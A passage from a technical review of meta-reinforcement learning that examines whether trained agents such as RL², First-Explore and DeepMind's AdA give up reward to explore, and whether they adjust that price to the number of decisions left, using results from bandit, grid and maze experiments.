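| 1000 | 50 | – | 944.1 | 847.4 | 889.8 |

With 10 pulls, the networks earned about as much as the Gittins index or slightly more. They could earn more because this version of the index assumes a task that never ends, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. Mishra and colleagues point out that a network can beat the index on short tasks by settling on an arm sooner. With 100 pulls, the networks still earned about as much as the index, but they earned less on long tasks with many arms.

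On the task with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 95% of what the Gittins index earned, and the greedy rule earned 87%. Because even the greedy rule scores this high, a better measure is the share of the index's advantage over the greedy rule that RL² achieved. With 50 arms, that share was about 96% at 100 pulls but only 59% at 500.

The shortfall came from the reinforcement learning, not from the size of the network. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins strategy, it earned as much as the Gittins strategy itself.

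These scores are only indirect evidence of how much immediate expected payoff the networks gave up for information. At 10 pulls they are hardly evidence at all, because the greedy rule does as well as the Gittins index. The greedy rule in this comparison treats each untried arm as if it had already given one success and one failure, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If its first arm fails, that arm's expected payoff drops to 1/3, so the rule moves to an untried arm, which now looks better. It gathers information this way without giving up any immediate expected payoff, and on short tasks with many arms, a network could do nearly all of its useful exploration the same way.

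Exploration matters more on longer tasks, but total reward is still a poor measure of how much an agent gives up to explore. Near the best strategy, an agent can give up noticeably more or less and end up with almost the same total. In the example with a spread of 1 and a noise of 1.5, an agent that makes three trials loses 3 on them and one that makes two loses 2, yet their expected returns differ by only about 0.01. An experimenter who saw only the returns would need a vast number of test tasks to tell the two agents apart.

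A low score is just as ambiguous, since an agent may give up the right amount of reward for information and then fail to use it. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, trained RL² on a version of Wang and colleagues' eleven-arm bandit, in which a low-reward arm reveals which of the others gives the large reward. Their RL² networks earned close to the ideal total on an ordinary two-armed bandit. On the eleven-arm task, RL² learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use what it revealed. A second kind of network, which also learned to predict its upcoming observations and rewards, found the ideal strategy.

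In that task, RL² gave up reward to get the information but then failed to benefit from it, so its total reward alone could wrongly suggest that it undervalued information. Information is worth less to an agent that uses it unreliably, and such an agent should be willing to give up less reward for it. The first pull may therefore again have been a fixed routine rather than a response to the information's value.

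Agents can even score well by exploring less. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandits and found that their gains came with more sophisticated exploitation. Models trained to imitate a UCB strategy often beat it by giving up on an arm early after a few bad rewards. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* varied how long the same bandit kept recurring. Agents did better in later episodes when it recurred for longer, but this result also concerns reward rather than how much agents gave up for information.

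### Strategies with a visible price

It is difficult to tell from a neural network's weights how much reward it will give up for information. Maes and colleagues avoided this difficulty in 2012 by searching for strategies written as short formulas. Each formula gives every arm a score, and the strategy pulls the arm with the highest score. A formula could use the arm's average reward so far, how much its rewards had varied, how many times it had been pulled, and the total number of pulls so far. The search covered 99,020 distinct strategies. They ran it separately for two-armed bandits with 10, 100 and 1,000 pulls, again with every success rate equally likely.

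Write r for an arm's average reward so far and n for the number of times the strategy has pulled it. The leading formulas were:

- for 10 pulls, √n × (r − 1/2)
- for 100 pulls, r + 1/(n + 1/2)
- for 1,000 pulls, r + 3/(n + 2)

The second and third formulas, for 100 and 1,000 pulls, add a bonus to the arm's average that shrinks as the arm is pulled more. The bonus is larger in the formula for 1,000 pulls. After ten pulls of an arm, it is 0.25, compared with 0.095 in the formula for 100. The formula for 10 pulls has no such bonus. When two arms have the same average above one half, it gives a higher score to the one that has been pulled more.

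A longer horizon produced a strategy that gives up more expected reward for information, as it should. For example, when one arm has succeeded in nine of ten pulls and the other in one of two, their expected payoffs are 0.83 and 0.50. The strategies for 10 and 100 pulls stay with the first arm, while the strategy for 1,000 pulls switches to the second, giving up 0.33 in expected reward to learn about it.

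Each of the three strategies is nonetheless a fixed routine whose formula does not include the number of pulls remaining. The search allowed formulas to include the number of pulls already made, from which a strategy tuned to one horizon could in effect work out how many were left, but the leading formula for each horizon does not use it. If we use the strategy for 1,000 pulls in a task that lasts only 13, and the record after 12 is the one just described, it will still give up 0.33 on the final pull, when no later choice can benefit.

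Maes and colleagues tested each formula at all three horizons to measure how such mismatches affect regret. The table gives average regret, so lower figures are better.

| Formula found for | Tested on 10 pulls | Tested on 100 pulls | Tested on 1,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls | 0.72 | 2.37 | 14.7 |
| 100 pulls | 0.76 | 1.85 | 8.46 |
| 1,000 pulls | 0.80 | 2.31 | 4.16 |

Each formula does best at the horizon it was found for, but a strategy meant for long tasks loses only a little on short ones. The strategy for 10 pulls, used on 1,000 pulls, loses more than three times as much as the strategy found for that horizon. An agent that explores too little may keep pulling the worse arm for the rest of the task, whereas exploring too much wastes only a few pulls.

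### Scaling between agents

Lange and Sprekeler's networks also trained for one horizon each, and their weights may encode what is explicit in the formulas. How much those networks explored did depend on the value of information during training. Every network had the same bonus for unpredictable choices, on the same schedule, so a leftover habit of choosing at random would have appeared in all conditions. Instead, exploration persisted only where later rewards could make up for the rewards lost by exploring. This is good evidence that training preserved exploration because of those later rewards.

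This is between-agent scaling, not evidence that any one network weighs those rewards when it chooses. On the first decision of a task, a network has no earlier action or reward to go on. Its input includes a time stamp, but Lange and Sprekeler scaled this to run from −1 to 1, so it indicates what fraction of the lifetime has passed, not how many decisions are left. Nothing else in the input gives the lifetime, the spread or the noise. A network trained where exploring is worthwhile and one trained where it isn't therefore start from the same input, but the first tries the unknown arm and the second takes the safe one. This difference can come only from their weights.

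## When a higher price stops exploration from being learned

Lange and Sprekeler kept the price of a first try at 1 and varied what the information was worth. The reverse experiment keeps the lifetime fixed and raises the price. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023; revised November 2024) proposes a training method, First-Explore, for tasks in which exploring means giving up reward. The revised experiments compare it with RL² and two newer meta-RL methods. An ideal agent would explore at every price tested, but most of the RL² networks stopped exploring as soon as it had any price.

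### A guaranteed payoff of 0 or 0.5

Their simplest task is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. One arm always gives the same reward, either 0 or 0.5 depending on the version of the task. The average rewards of the other nine arms vary from task to task, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and individual rewards vary slightly around each arm's average. Trying an unknown arm for the first time therefore gives up nothing in expectation when the guaranteed reward is 0, and 0.5 when it is 0.5.

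This is little reward to give up for the information. Suppose the agent tries one unknown arm once and then stays with whichever of the two arms looks better. Each later pull then gains at least 0.13 on average, so the agent recovers that reward within four of the 99 remaining pulls. By the same calculation, an ideal agent would try an unknown arm even if the guaranteed arm gave a reward of 1.4.

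The table gives the average total reward per task.

| Method | Guaranteed arm pays 0 | Guaranteed arm pays 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | 117.9 | 56.1 |
| UCB | 116.1 | 116.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 122.7 | 123.3 |
| First-Explore | 128.4 | 127.7 |

An agent that always takes the guaranteed 0.5 earns exactly 50, and four of the five RL² training runs produced such an agent. The fifth must have earned about 80 to bring the average to 56.1. Lange and Sprekeler's networks also learned different strategies depending on the random seed, but only near the boundary where exploring is barely worthwhile, and this task is far from that boundary.

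RL² earned less in the version with the higher guaranteed payoff, even though raising that payoff only adds reward. A network that made the same choices in both versions would earn at least as much with the higher payoff. The guaranteed arm is rarely the best one, since at least one of the nine unknown arms has an average above 0.5 in 96% of tasks. The other three methods earned almost the same in both versions.

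RL² did not suffer from poorly chosen training settings either. Norman and Clune tuned RL²'s settings separately at each guaranteed payoff, which they did not do for First-Explore. They also trained RL² for 40 hours and First-Explore for 20, because RL² was still improving after 10 hours.

With a guaranteed payoff of 0, a greedy rule would try new arms until one looked better than 0, then stay with it as long as it still looked better. By a rough calculation, this rule would earn less than 100. RL² earned 117.9, so it must sometimes have left an arm that already looked good to try another, which means giving up expected reward. RL² networks could therefore learn to give up reward for information about these nine arms when the first tries didn't require giving up any. They usually failed to learn this when the first tries meant giving up 0.5.

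### Treasure rooms and mazes

In the second task, the Dark Treasure Room, the agent moves around a grid of 81 squares with eight hidden objects. It starts in the middle, observes only its own coordinates, and has nine steps per episode. At each step it can move or stand still. When it reaches an object, it receives the object's value, which may be negative. The room stays the same for ten episodes, so the agent can return to good objects and avoid bad ones.

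The objects' values are spread evenly between a lowest value and 2. When the lowest value is −4, an object is worth −1 on average, so a first visit has an exploration cost of 1. A third of the objects have positive values, which average 1. An agent that returns only to these objects therefore gains 1/3 on average per discovered object in each later episode, and a first visit is worthwhile if more than three episodes follow it. Nine episodes follow a visit in the first episode, so its expected net gain is 9 × 1/3 − 1 = 2.

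Norman and Clune repeated the experiment after raising the lowest values, which reduces the reward lost by exploring. They also trained two methods besides RL². VariBAD learns a separate estimate of which task the agent is in and uses it to choose actions. HyperX adds a bonus for exploring during training and reduces it steadily to zero. The last four columns of the table give average total reward.

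| Lowest value | Expected reward of a first visit | Expected gain in each later episode | Later episodes needed | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| −2.83 | −0.41 | 0.41 | more than 1 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| −3.46 | −0.73 | 0.37 | more than 2 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| −4 | −1 | 0.33 | more than 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

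All three comparison methods did reasonably well when every object was worth having. When the lowest object value was −4, RL² and VariBAD learned almost immediately to stand still, which earns 0, and HyperX also ended up mostly standing still.

Most of the decline comes in the first version where a first visit loses reward. RL² earned 65% as much as First-Explore when a first visit was worth 1, but only 9% when it lost 0.41. An ideal agent recovers that loss in a single later episode. Lowering the minimum value makes the information less valuable and the loss larger, but a first visit in episode one still has an expected net gain of 3.3, 2.6 and 2.0 in the three harder versions. RL² therefore almost stops exploring in versions where an ideal agent would readily explore.

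The third task, Ray Maze, has more complicated observations. The agent moves through a randomly generated maze and receives 15 readings of the distance to the walls around it. The maze contains three goals, each of which has a 30% chance of being a treasure worth 1 and a 70% chance of being a trap worth −1. The readings show where a goal is, but not whether it is a treasure or a trap. Only the first goal the agent reaches in an episode counts, and each maze lasts four episodes.

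A first visit to a goal has an expected reward of −0.4 and adds an expected 0.3 in each later episode, so it is worthwhile when at least two episodes follow. In the first episode it is worth −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5. If that goal is a trap, which has probability 0.7, trying another in the second episode is worth 0.2. A further try in the third episode would lose 0.1, so an ideal agent stops exploring after the second. The best plan's expected total is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64. RL² and VariBAD earned 0 in every run, HyperX averaged 0.07, and First-Explore averaged 0.5.

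### Why training removes exploration

Norman and Clune explain the failure by the order in which a network acquires its skills. Information is worth something only to an agent that can use it, and early in training the network can't. Suppose that in the rooms with a lowest value of −4, the network returns to a good object with probability p in each later episode. Its expected gain from a first visit in episode one is then

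−1 + 9 × p/3 = 3p − 1,

which is negative unless p is above 1/3. Below that level, visiting new squares really does reduce the network's total reward, so the training algorithm makes such visits less likely. The network then finds fewer objects and gets less practice at returning to them, so p stays low.

The same calculation gives a threshold of 2/9 for the rooms with a lowest value of −3.46, 1/9 for those with −2.83, and 4/9 for the maze. RL² earned hardly any more in the rooms with the lowest threshold than in those with the highest, though they should have been much easier to learn if the threshold were the whole explanation. The calculation assumes that a network loses nothing when it fails to return to a good object. But an untrained network also wanders into bad objects, and it can avoid all those losses by standing still.

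The bandit has a similar shortcut, which is to always take the guaranteed arm. When that arm gives a reward of 0.5, the shortcut earns 50 per task without any memory, while picking arms at random earns about 5. First-Explore earned 78 more than the shortcut, but to do that a network has to try arms, remember the reward from each, and choose accordingly. Exploring well adds more reward than the shortcut in this task, yet training usually stopped at the shortcut. How easily training can find an improvement seems to matter more here than how much reward it adds.

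Longer training did not help in the rooms. The rewards of RL² and VariBAD went to zero early and stayed there. HyperX's reward rose throughout training. To check whether this was slow progress, Norman and Clune also trained it for ten times as long and for a tenth as long, and each time its reward rose to just below zero by the end of the run. The reward rose because the network moved less as its bonus shrank, and so ran into fewer bad objects.

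These results rule out slow learning as the cause of the failure and show that a temporary bonus does not always prevent it. They fit the explanation that the networks stopped exploring before they could use what they found, but they do not isolate that cause. A more direct test would take an RL² network that had learned to explore with a guaranteed payoff of 0 and continue training it with a payoff of 0.5. This network could already use what it finds, so it should keep exploring if the explanation is right.

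This failure makes it harder to infer from a network's behavior how it values information. A network may always take the guaranteed arm because it learned that exploring isn't worthwhile, or because it never learned to use the results. Telling whether the network is right not to explore or its training failed requires calculating what an ideal agent would do.

### Training the explorer separately

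First-Explore uses two policies, one for exploring and one for exploiting, which share a network but have separate output layers. The exploit policy is trained to maximize reward in its current episode, using what the exploratory episodes have revealed. The explore policy gets credit for the reward that the exploit policy earns in the next episode, and its own reward doesn't count.

This removes the obstacle in early training. The explore policy is not penalized for stepping on a bad object, so it does not learn to stand still. Its movements are random at first, but they still find some good objects, which the exploit policy can learn to return to. As the exploit policy improves, its reward better indicates which exploratory episodes were useful, so the explore policy improves too.

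After both policies are trained, a search tries different numbers of exploratory episodes before the exploit policy takes over for the rest of the task, and keeps the number with the highest average total. In the bandit, where each pull is an episode, five training runs ended up with different numbers because their explore and exploit policies differed in quality.

Only this search takes into account the reward lost by exploring, so the explore policy has no reason to stop, however large that loss is. The 2023 version includes an experiment on a bandit with ten unknown arms and no guaranteed one. The explore policy tried every arm once and then moved to those that gave high rewards. After that, its average reward fell steadily and eventually became negative. Norman and Clune think it was checking whether the arms that had looked bad really were bad. That information has some value, but an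 agent that counted the reward it was giving up would have stopped well before its average reward became negative.

First-Explore chooses the number of exploratory episodes in advance, so that number can't depend on what the agent finds. In the maze, an agent that explores perfectly for one episode and exploits perfectly for three earns 0.5, which is what First-Explore earned. The best plan earns 0.14 more by exploring a second time only when the first goal was a trap.

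The maze also shows how First-Explore could seem to respond to the horizon. If both policies were flawless and each exploratory episode tried a new goal, the search would choose no exploratory episodes for tasks of one or two episodes, one for tasks of three to five, two for tasks of six to nine, and three for longer tasks. Exploration would increase with the horizon while the weights stayed the same, as in within-agent scaling. However, the increase would come from the search, because the explore policy's training objective does not depend on how many episodes are left.

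First-Explore's scores therefore show that the tasks reward exploration and that a network can learn to explore in them, but not that a network takes the price of exploring into account. First-Explore also differs from RL² in several other ways. It used a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and its own training loss, while the other methods ran on existing code with different networks. In the rooms, First-Explore trained for 50 hours and the other methods for 10, although Norman and Clune stopped the other methods only after their behavior had settled.

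The 2023 version included a comparison transformer with the same architecture, trained to maximize its reward in each episode with no credit for later ones. It mostly stood still in the treasure rooms, so the architecture alone was not enough to produce exploration. But a network that gets no credit for later reward has no reason to give up immediate reward for information. A closer comparison would train the same transformer on total reward across all the episodes.

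Ignoring the explorer's losses also creates a safety problem, which Norman and Clune illustrate with a robot learning a recipe in someone's home. The robot can make bad meals while it learns, but it should not injure anyone, and the explore policy might take dangerous actions to learn the recipe even if they are penalized. Norman and Clune suggest training both policies with an unlimited penalty for harm, but note that such a strong penalty could also prevent the robot from learning.

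### RL² networks that did learn to pay

Lange and Sprekeler's RL² networks learned to explore at an expected price of 1 per pull, twice the price at which most of the networks in the ten-arm bandit failed to learn to explore. So the price alone can't explain the failure. The potential gain doesn't explain it either, because it was slightly larger in the ten-arm bandit. With 100 decisions, a spread of 3 and a noise of 1, exploring well in Lange and Sprekeler's bandit adds about 70 to the reward from the safe arm. In the ten-arm bandit, it adds about 78.

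One difference is the number of unknown arms. With one unknown arm, a network can benefit from exploring simply by pulling that arm again if its payoff was higher than the safe arm's. A network that still chooses at random will do this half the time, so training soon includes many examples of finding a good arm and then using it. With nine unknown arms, a random choice repeats the good arm only one time in ten. The network also has to store which arm gave which payoff, rather than just whether the last result was good.

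A network can learn to give up reward for information even when there are many arms. Wang and colleagues' RL² network, trained on tasks with eleven arms, learned to give up 0.85 in expected reward on its first pull. However, the informative arm was the same in every task, so the network did not have to search for it each time.

The training schedule also differed. While the discount factor was still low, the bonus for unpredictable choices kept Lange and Sprekeler's networks trying both arms. Meanwhile, the networks could learn to repeat a pull that had gone well, since that is rewarded immediately. By the time the discount factor was high enough for later rewards to reinforce exploration, the networks may already have been able to use what they found. First-Explore's policies develop in a similar order, learning to exploit the results of random behavior before they learn to explore well.

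There is no direct evidence for either explanation. Lange and Sprekeler report that reducing the bonus gradually was important for training their networks, but they give no results without the gradual reduction. HyperX also reduced its bonus gradually and still failed in the treasure rooms, but its bonus and task were different. The two sets of experiments also differ in their payoffs, networks and code. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could train RL² on the ten-arm bandit with Lange and Sprekeler's schedule, then repeat this with fewer and fewer unknown arms. If the schedule is what matters, the networks should explore even with nine unknown arms.

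### Making exploration free during training

Several other methods avoid the failure by not counting the reward an agent loses while it explores. E-RL², a 2018 variant of RL², ignores the reward from early episodes. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) states that ordinary RL² training can collapse into greedy behavior and that ignoring this early reward mostly prevents the collapse.

Norman and Clune point out two drawbacks of free episodes. When the agent finally earns a reward, the training algorithm has to determine which earlier episodes made it possible. The number of free episodes is also the same for every task, easy or hard. First-Explore avoids the first problem by following each exploratory episode with an exploit episode during training, and its number of exploratory episodes can be chosen after training.

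Researchers who train language models have adopted related ideas. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) trains a model to search for information over several attempts at a question, with an option to set the reward for chosen exploratory attempts to zero. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the reward is the number of times the model completes the task within a limited number of steps. Failed attempts use up steps but never earn a negative reward, so a model that does nothing scores no higher than one that tries and fails.

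These designs may make exploration easier to learn, but they also remove or reduce its price. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) offers a way to help training without changing what an ideal agent should pay. The designer assigns a score to each situation, including what the agent has learned so far, and the agent receives the change in this score from one step to the next as a temporary extra reward. These changes largely cancel out over a whole task, so the same strategy earns the most with or without the extra reward.

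In experiments on bandits with payoffs of 1 or 0, rewards of this kind made meta-RL training more efficient, and the networks did not pursue the added reward at the expense of the real one. Such rewards could in principle help an RL² network through the period before it can use what it finds, without changing the guaranteed arm's payoff of 0.5 or the reward given up by trying an unknown arm. But the designer has to choose the score by hand, and a score that overstates or understates the value of information could slow learning.

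## One trained agent with more or less time left

A network that has learned to give up reward for information may give up the same amount whether it has ten decisions left or a hundred. To find out, an experimenter has to keep the network's weights fixed and change the length of the task. If nothing in the network's input indicates that length, it can't adjust its first choices accordingly, however well it weighs information. Even an ideal agent would explore too much in a task of 10 decisions if it assumed that every task lasted 50.

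### A small certain reward and larger ones in unknown places

After their bandit experiments, Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² networks to find rewards on a six-by-six grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and moves one square at a time. The grid has three goals, which the agent can't see. The goal with the smallest reward is in the same square in every task. The medium reward is in one of five squares partway across the grid, and the largest is in one of the 11 squares of the outermost row and column. These two goals move only between tasks. When the agent reaches a goal, it receives the reward and returns to the start, so it can go back and collect the same reward again.

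Lange and Sprekeler trained a separate set of networks for each of several lifetimes, with a million tasks per network. Networks trained on short lifetimes walked repeatedly to the small, certain reward. Those trained on longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those trained on the longest searched for the distant one. Example runs from networks trained on 10, 20 and 50 moves show the three strategies. Networks trained on longer lifetimes also steered around the smaller rewards, which would have sent them back to the start. After finding the largest reward, a network stopped searching and took a shorter route back to it.

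A rough calculation shows why the lifetime matters. The distant goal can be in any of 11 squares, which are five to ten moves from the start. An agent can search them by walking to one end and following the edge of the grid. If the goal is equally likely to be in any of the squares, this search takes 10 moves on average and 15 at most. The table gives the results of this search under the same assumption.

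| Moves in the task | Chance of finding the distant goal | Average number of return visits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 100% | 1.3 |
| 50 | 100% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 100% | 12.7 |

With 10 moves, the agent almost never has time to use what it learns about the distant goal, but with 50 it can use that information several times. The networks' strategies therefore changed in the right direction.

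It is less clear that the networks gave up any reward to get this information. The reward an agent gives up by searching is what it would have earned from the small reward in the same number of moves, minus the expected reward from finding the distant goal. If the largest reward is greater than what the small one yields in ten moves, an agent that completes a search gives up nothing on average. A lifetime of 10 moves also cuts off almost half of all searches before they succeed, so training on it can discourage searching for a reason unrelated to later visits. Lange and Sprekeler measured which goals the networks visited and their total reward, but neither measurement shows how much reward the networks gave up by searching.

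### Changing the lifetime after training

The three strategies came from different networks, so they are another case of between-agent scaling. But Lange and Sprekeler also tested each network on lifetimes it had not trained on. When they gave every network 100 moves, those trained on short lifetimes still walked only to the small reward. A network trained on 10 moves now had ten times as many, enough for about 13 return visits to the distant goal, but it did not search for it. In the earlier example, this would be like a network that trained on 2 pulls and kept taking the sure machine when it had 200.

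In a further test, they varied both the training lifetime and the test lifetime. Reward per move fell as the difference between the two grew, whether the test was longer or shorter than the training. These figures are comparable only between networks tested on the same lifetime, because even an ideal agent gets less reward per move in a short task, where its search takes up a larger share of the moves.

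The networks behaved as if they had a fixed routine for one lifetime, but the test doesn't show that they would ignore a longer lifetime if they could observe it. Their only information about time was the time stamp, which in training ran from −1 at the start of a task to 1 at the end. Lange and Sprekeler do not specify how they scaled it when the lifetime changed. If they stretched it to fit, the time stamp would have risen by 0.02 per move instead of 0.22 for a network trained on 10 moves, and the network could in principle have detected the longer task from the second move. If they kept the old scale, the time stamp would have reached 21 by the end, far outside the training range. Either way, the first input was the same as in training. Training also didn't reward learning what a different rate meant, because the rate was the same in every training task.

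Lange and Sprekeler point out that engineers want a controller trained in simulation to adapt quickly to a real robot, so that it does little damage while it learns. Training for quick adaptation means training for a short horizon, which favors strategies that explore too little to find the best behavior. By the same reasoning, the controller may keep exploring too little even if it later has plenty of time.

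### Turning to the nearer goal when time runs out

Another result seems to point the other way. Networks that had been collecting a distant reward went to the small reward instead once too few moves remained to reach the distant one again. Their weights didn't change, so the same network made different choices depending on how much time it had left.

This sensitivity to time concerns how the network exploits what it already knows. Suppose the distant goal is eight moves away and worth 10, and the small one is two moves away and worth 1. With eight moves left, the agent should make one last trip to the distant goal. With seven left, it can't get there, but it can collect the small reward three times. It knows where both goals are, and neither trip would teach it anything it could use later. The value of information is zero in both cases, so we can't use the switch between goals to measure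 how much reward the agent would give up for information.

The network can change course at the right moment just by comparing the length of a route with the time left. To estimate the value of a search, it would also have to account for how likely the search is to succeed and how often it could use the result. It could time the change correctly without estimating that value, for example by learning to search at the start of every task, keep returning to whatever it found, and walk to the small reward once the time stamp passed a certain value.

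The switch may depend on the fraction of the lifetime left rather than the exact number of moves. The example runs lasted 100 moves, although the networks in them had trained on 50 at most. If a network trained on 50 moves switched only near the end of 100, it must have used a time stamp stretched to show the fraction left, rather than a count of its own moves. The last tenth is 5 moves in a task of 50 but 10 in a task of 100, so an agent that learned its rule on the shorter task would abandon the distant goal too early on the longer one.

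In a better test of the same networks, an experimenter could hold the agent at the start until 40, 20 or 10 moves remained, then release it. The agent would know equally little about the distant goal each time, and the time stamp would indicate how much of its lifetime was left. If it searched with 40 moves left but walked to the small reward with 10, its willingness to search would depend on how much time it had left to use what it found.

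### Running a bandit network past its usual end

Some networks do well on tasks longer than the ones they were trained on. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on two-armed bandits that lasted 20 pulls. The networks received their past actions and rewards, but no separate indication of time. On tasks of the usual length, they earned almost exactly as much as the ideal agent. In three example tasks that ran for 30 pulls, a network's regret stayed close to the ideal agent's.

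The grid networks did badly at new lifetimes because a longer lifetime made a different goal worth looking for. In a two-armed bandit, by contrast, the same strategy suits both 20 and 30 pulls. The agent tries both arms early, settles on the one that looks better, and spends most of the ten extra pulls on that arm. The network also couldn't have responded to the longer task by exploring more at the start, because its input didn't show that the task was longer until the twenty-first pull.

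The benchmark wouldn't have revealed such an adjustment either, because Mikulik and colleagues compared the networks with the Gittins index for discounted rewards, which ignores how many pulls are left. Close agreement with the index is evidence that the networks learned from their results correctly, but we can infer little from it about whether they respond to the number of pulls left.

Mikulik and colleagues also trained a second network to translate the first network's internal activity into the ideal agent's memory, and the translated memory led to nearly the same results. When rewards are 1 or 0, the ideal agent only has to remember how many successes and failures each arm has had. These counts add up to the number of pulls so far, so if every task lasts 20 pulls, an agent that remembers them can also work out how many are left. Tests on tasks of a single length, run at their usual pace,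 therefore can't fully separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of time.

### The same evidence with one choice or six

The Horizon Task avoids this problem. Each game starts with four fixed pulls, which show either both arms twice or one arm three times and the other once, followed by one or six free choices. The fixed pulls are matched between the short and long games. In the version that Binz and Schulz gave their networks, one arm has an average reward of 40 or 60, and the other's average is higher or lower by 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30. Individual rewards vary around each arm's average with a standard deviation of 8. The network receives the fixed pulls and their rewards as if it had made the choices itself.

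Binz and Schulz analyzed only the first free choice, when the only systematic difference between short and long games is how many choices follow. Unlike the networks in the grid, the networks they studied could observe this difference, because an input marked each game as short or long. These networks chose the less familiar arm more often in long games, and a preference for unfamiliar arms that is the same at both horizons can't explain that.

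Even an agent that ignores the value of information would sometimes prefer the less familiar arm. Suppose both arms have averaged 40 so far, one over three pulls and the other over one. The average across all games is 50, and a single low reward is more likely to be bad luck than three are. By a rough calculation, the less familiar arm's expected reward is about a point higher, so an ideal agent would choose it even in a short game. This advantage is the same in long games, so comparing short and long games removes its effect.

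Binz and Schulz report how often the networks chose the less familiar arm, but not how many points they gave up to do so. An experimenter could measure this with the same design, because the observed averages vary between games. The experimenter would find how far the less familiar arm's average has to fall behind before a network stops choosing it, in long games and in short ones. The difference between those two gaps is how many points the network would give up for the information.

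### Fewer bits, less adjustment

Choices of the less familiar arm increased more in networks that were allowed more storage for their weights. Binz and Schulz used 100 different storage limits, equivalent to between about 144 and 14,400 bits, and a tight limit forced the weights to be imprecise. Choices of the arm with the lower average also increased, but by less, and that increase did not depend on the limit.

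To adjust to the horizon, a network has to track which arm is less familiar and combine this with the horizon input. A tight limit on bits leaves room for only part of this, and training favors the part that yields the most reward. So even with perfect training, a network could fail to respond to the horizon because the adjustment would add too little reward for the bits it needs.

In a separate bandit experiment where every game lasted ten pulls, Binz and Schulz compared networks with known exploration rules. The networks with the least storage mostly chose arms by their average rewards, with a lot of randomness. Above about 144 bits, the networks' choices increasingly resembled Thompson sampling. A small additional preference for uncertain arms appeared only above about 1,440 bits. Thompson sampling responds to uncertainty but not to the number of choices left, so responding to uncertainty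 seems to need less storage than also seeking out uncertain arms for information to use later. But the analysis had no term for the number of choices left, so it couldn't detect whether the larger networks' behavior depended on it.

The Horizon Task experiment is the clearest evidence so far of within-agent scaling, but it used only two horizons, so the agent may have learned a separate routine for each. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to train a network on several horizons and test it on one it had not seen. The arm from the earlier calculations, whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, can illustrate such a test. An ideal agent tries this arm instead of taking a guaranteed payoff if that payoff is below 0.556 with two decisions left, 0.591 with three and 0.616 with four. Suppose a network trains on two and four decisions, with the number left as an input,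 and then faces three. If it reuses its routine for two decisions, it will refuse the arm at guaranteed payoffs of both 0.57 and 0.60. If it reuses its routine for four, it will try the arm at both. If it uses the correct threshold for three, it will try the arm at 0.57 and refuse it at 0.60.

A network could also pass this test by setting a price roughly midway between the prices it had learned for two and four decisions. That would still be a graded response to the horizon, which two stored routines could not produce. Testing the network on a horizon well outside the training range would make this shortcut less likely to work.

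### An agent that could see how many trials it had

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind used meta-RL to train a much larger agent, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), in a simulated three-dimensional world. AdA moves and combines objects to reach a goal, but some of the rules for what happens when objects meet are hidden. The world resets after each trial, but AdA keeps its memory across trials of the same task. The horizon varied during training, from one to six trials per task, and AdA's input included the number of trials remaining and the time until the last trial.

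Bauer and colleagues checked whether AdA used this information. On 1,000 new tasks, they compared its first-trial scores when it had only one trial and when it had eight. If AdA gave up reward early to do better later, its first-trial score should have been lower when seven more trials followed. The scores were almost identical, from the tasks where AdA did worst to those where it did best.

Norman and Clune cite this work as showing that AdA "always maximized current episode return" (their "episode" is a trial here). Bauer and colleagues more cautiously conclude only that AdA does not use the number of trials in any way that affects its score. They add that this might be the best policy for their tasks or a limitation of how they trained the agent.

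Equal scores alone don't show that AdA maximized its reward in the first trial, because it could have had a fixed routine that gave up the same amount of reward whether one trial remained or eight. But Bauer and colleagues also trained an agent only on single-trial tasks, so it had no reason to explore for the sake of later trials. AdA scored as well as this agent when it had one trial, and its first-trial score was the same when it had eight, so there is no sign that it gave up reward in either case. Together, the two comparisons support Norman and Clune's reading better than the original conclusion does by itself. They can't rule out small losses, or losses on some tasks that were hidden by gains on others.

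Eight trials was also outside the range that AdA trained on, so comparing one trial with six would have been a fairer test of whether it had learned to use the number of trials.

### Exploration without a price

AdA explored by trying different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then reached the goal faster in later trials. With more trials, its score in the last trial improved on more than 80% of the test tasks. Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after 13, while those trained on up to 24 improved for longer.

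AdA probably gave up no reward for most of this exploration. It receives reward only while the goal is satisfied, so it has none to lose until it finds a solution. In one test task, the object AdA needs is hidden behind one of two large objects at opposite ends of the world, and AdA has time to reach only one of them per trial. Neither looks better at first, so AdA loses nothing by choosing either, and it learns from the first trial where to go in the second. An agent that maximized reward only in the current trial would gain the same information.

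In these tasks, once the agent has a solution, looking for a better one means giving up some reward. Suppose the agent loses 10 seconds of reward in the current trial by looking for a shortcut, and finding it would add 10 seconds of reward in each later trial. With seven later trials, looking is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than one in seven, but in the last trial it is never worthwhile.

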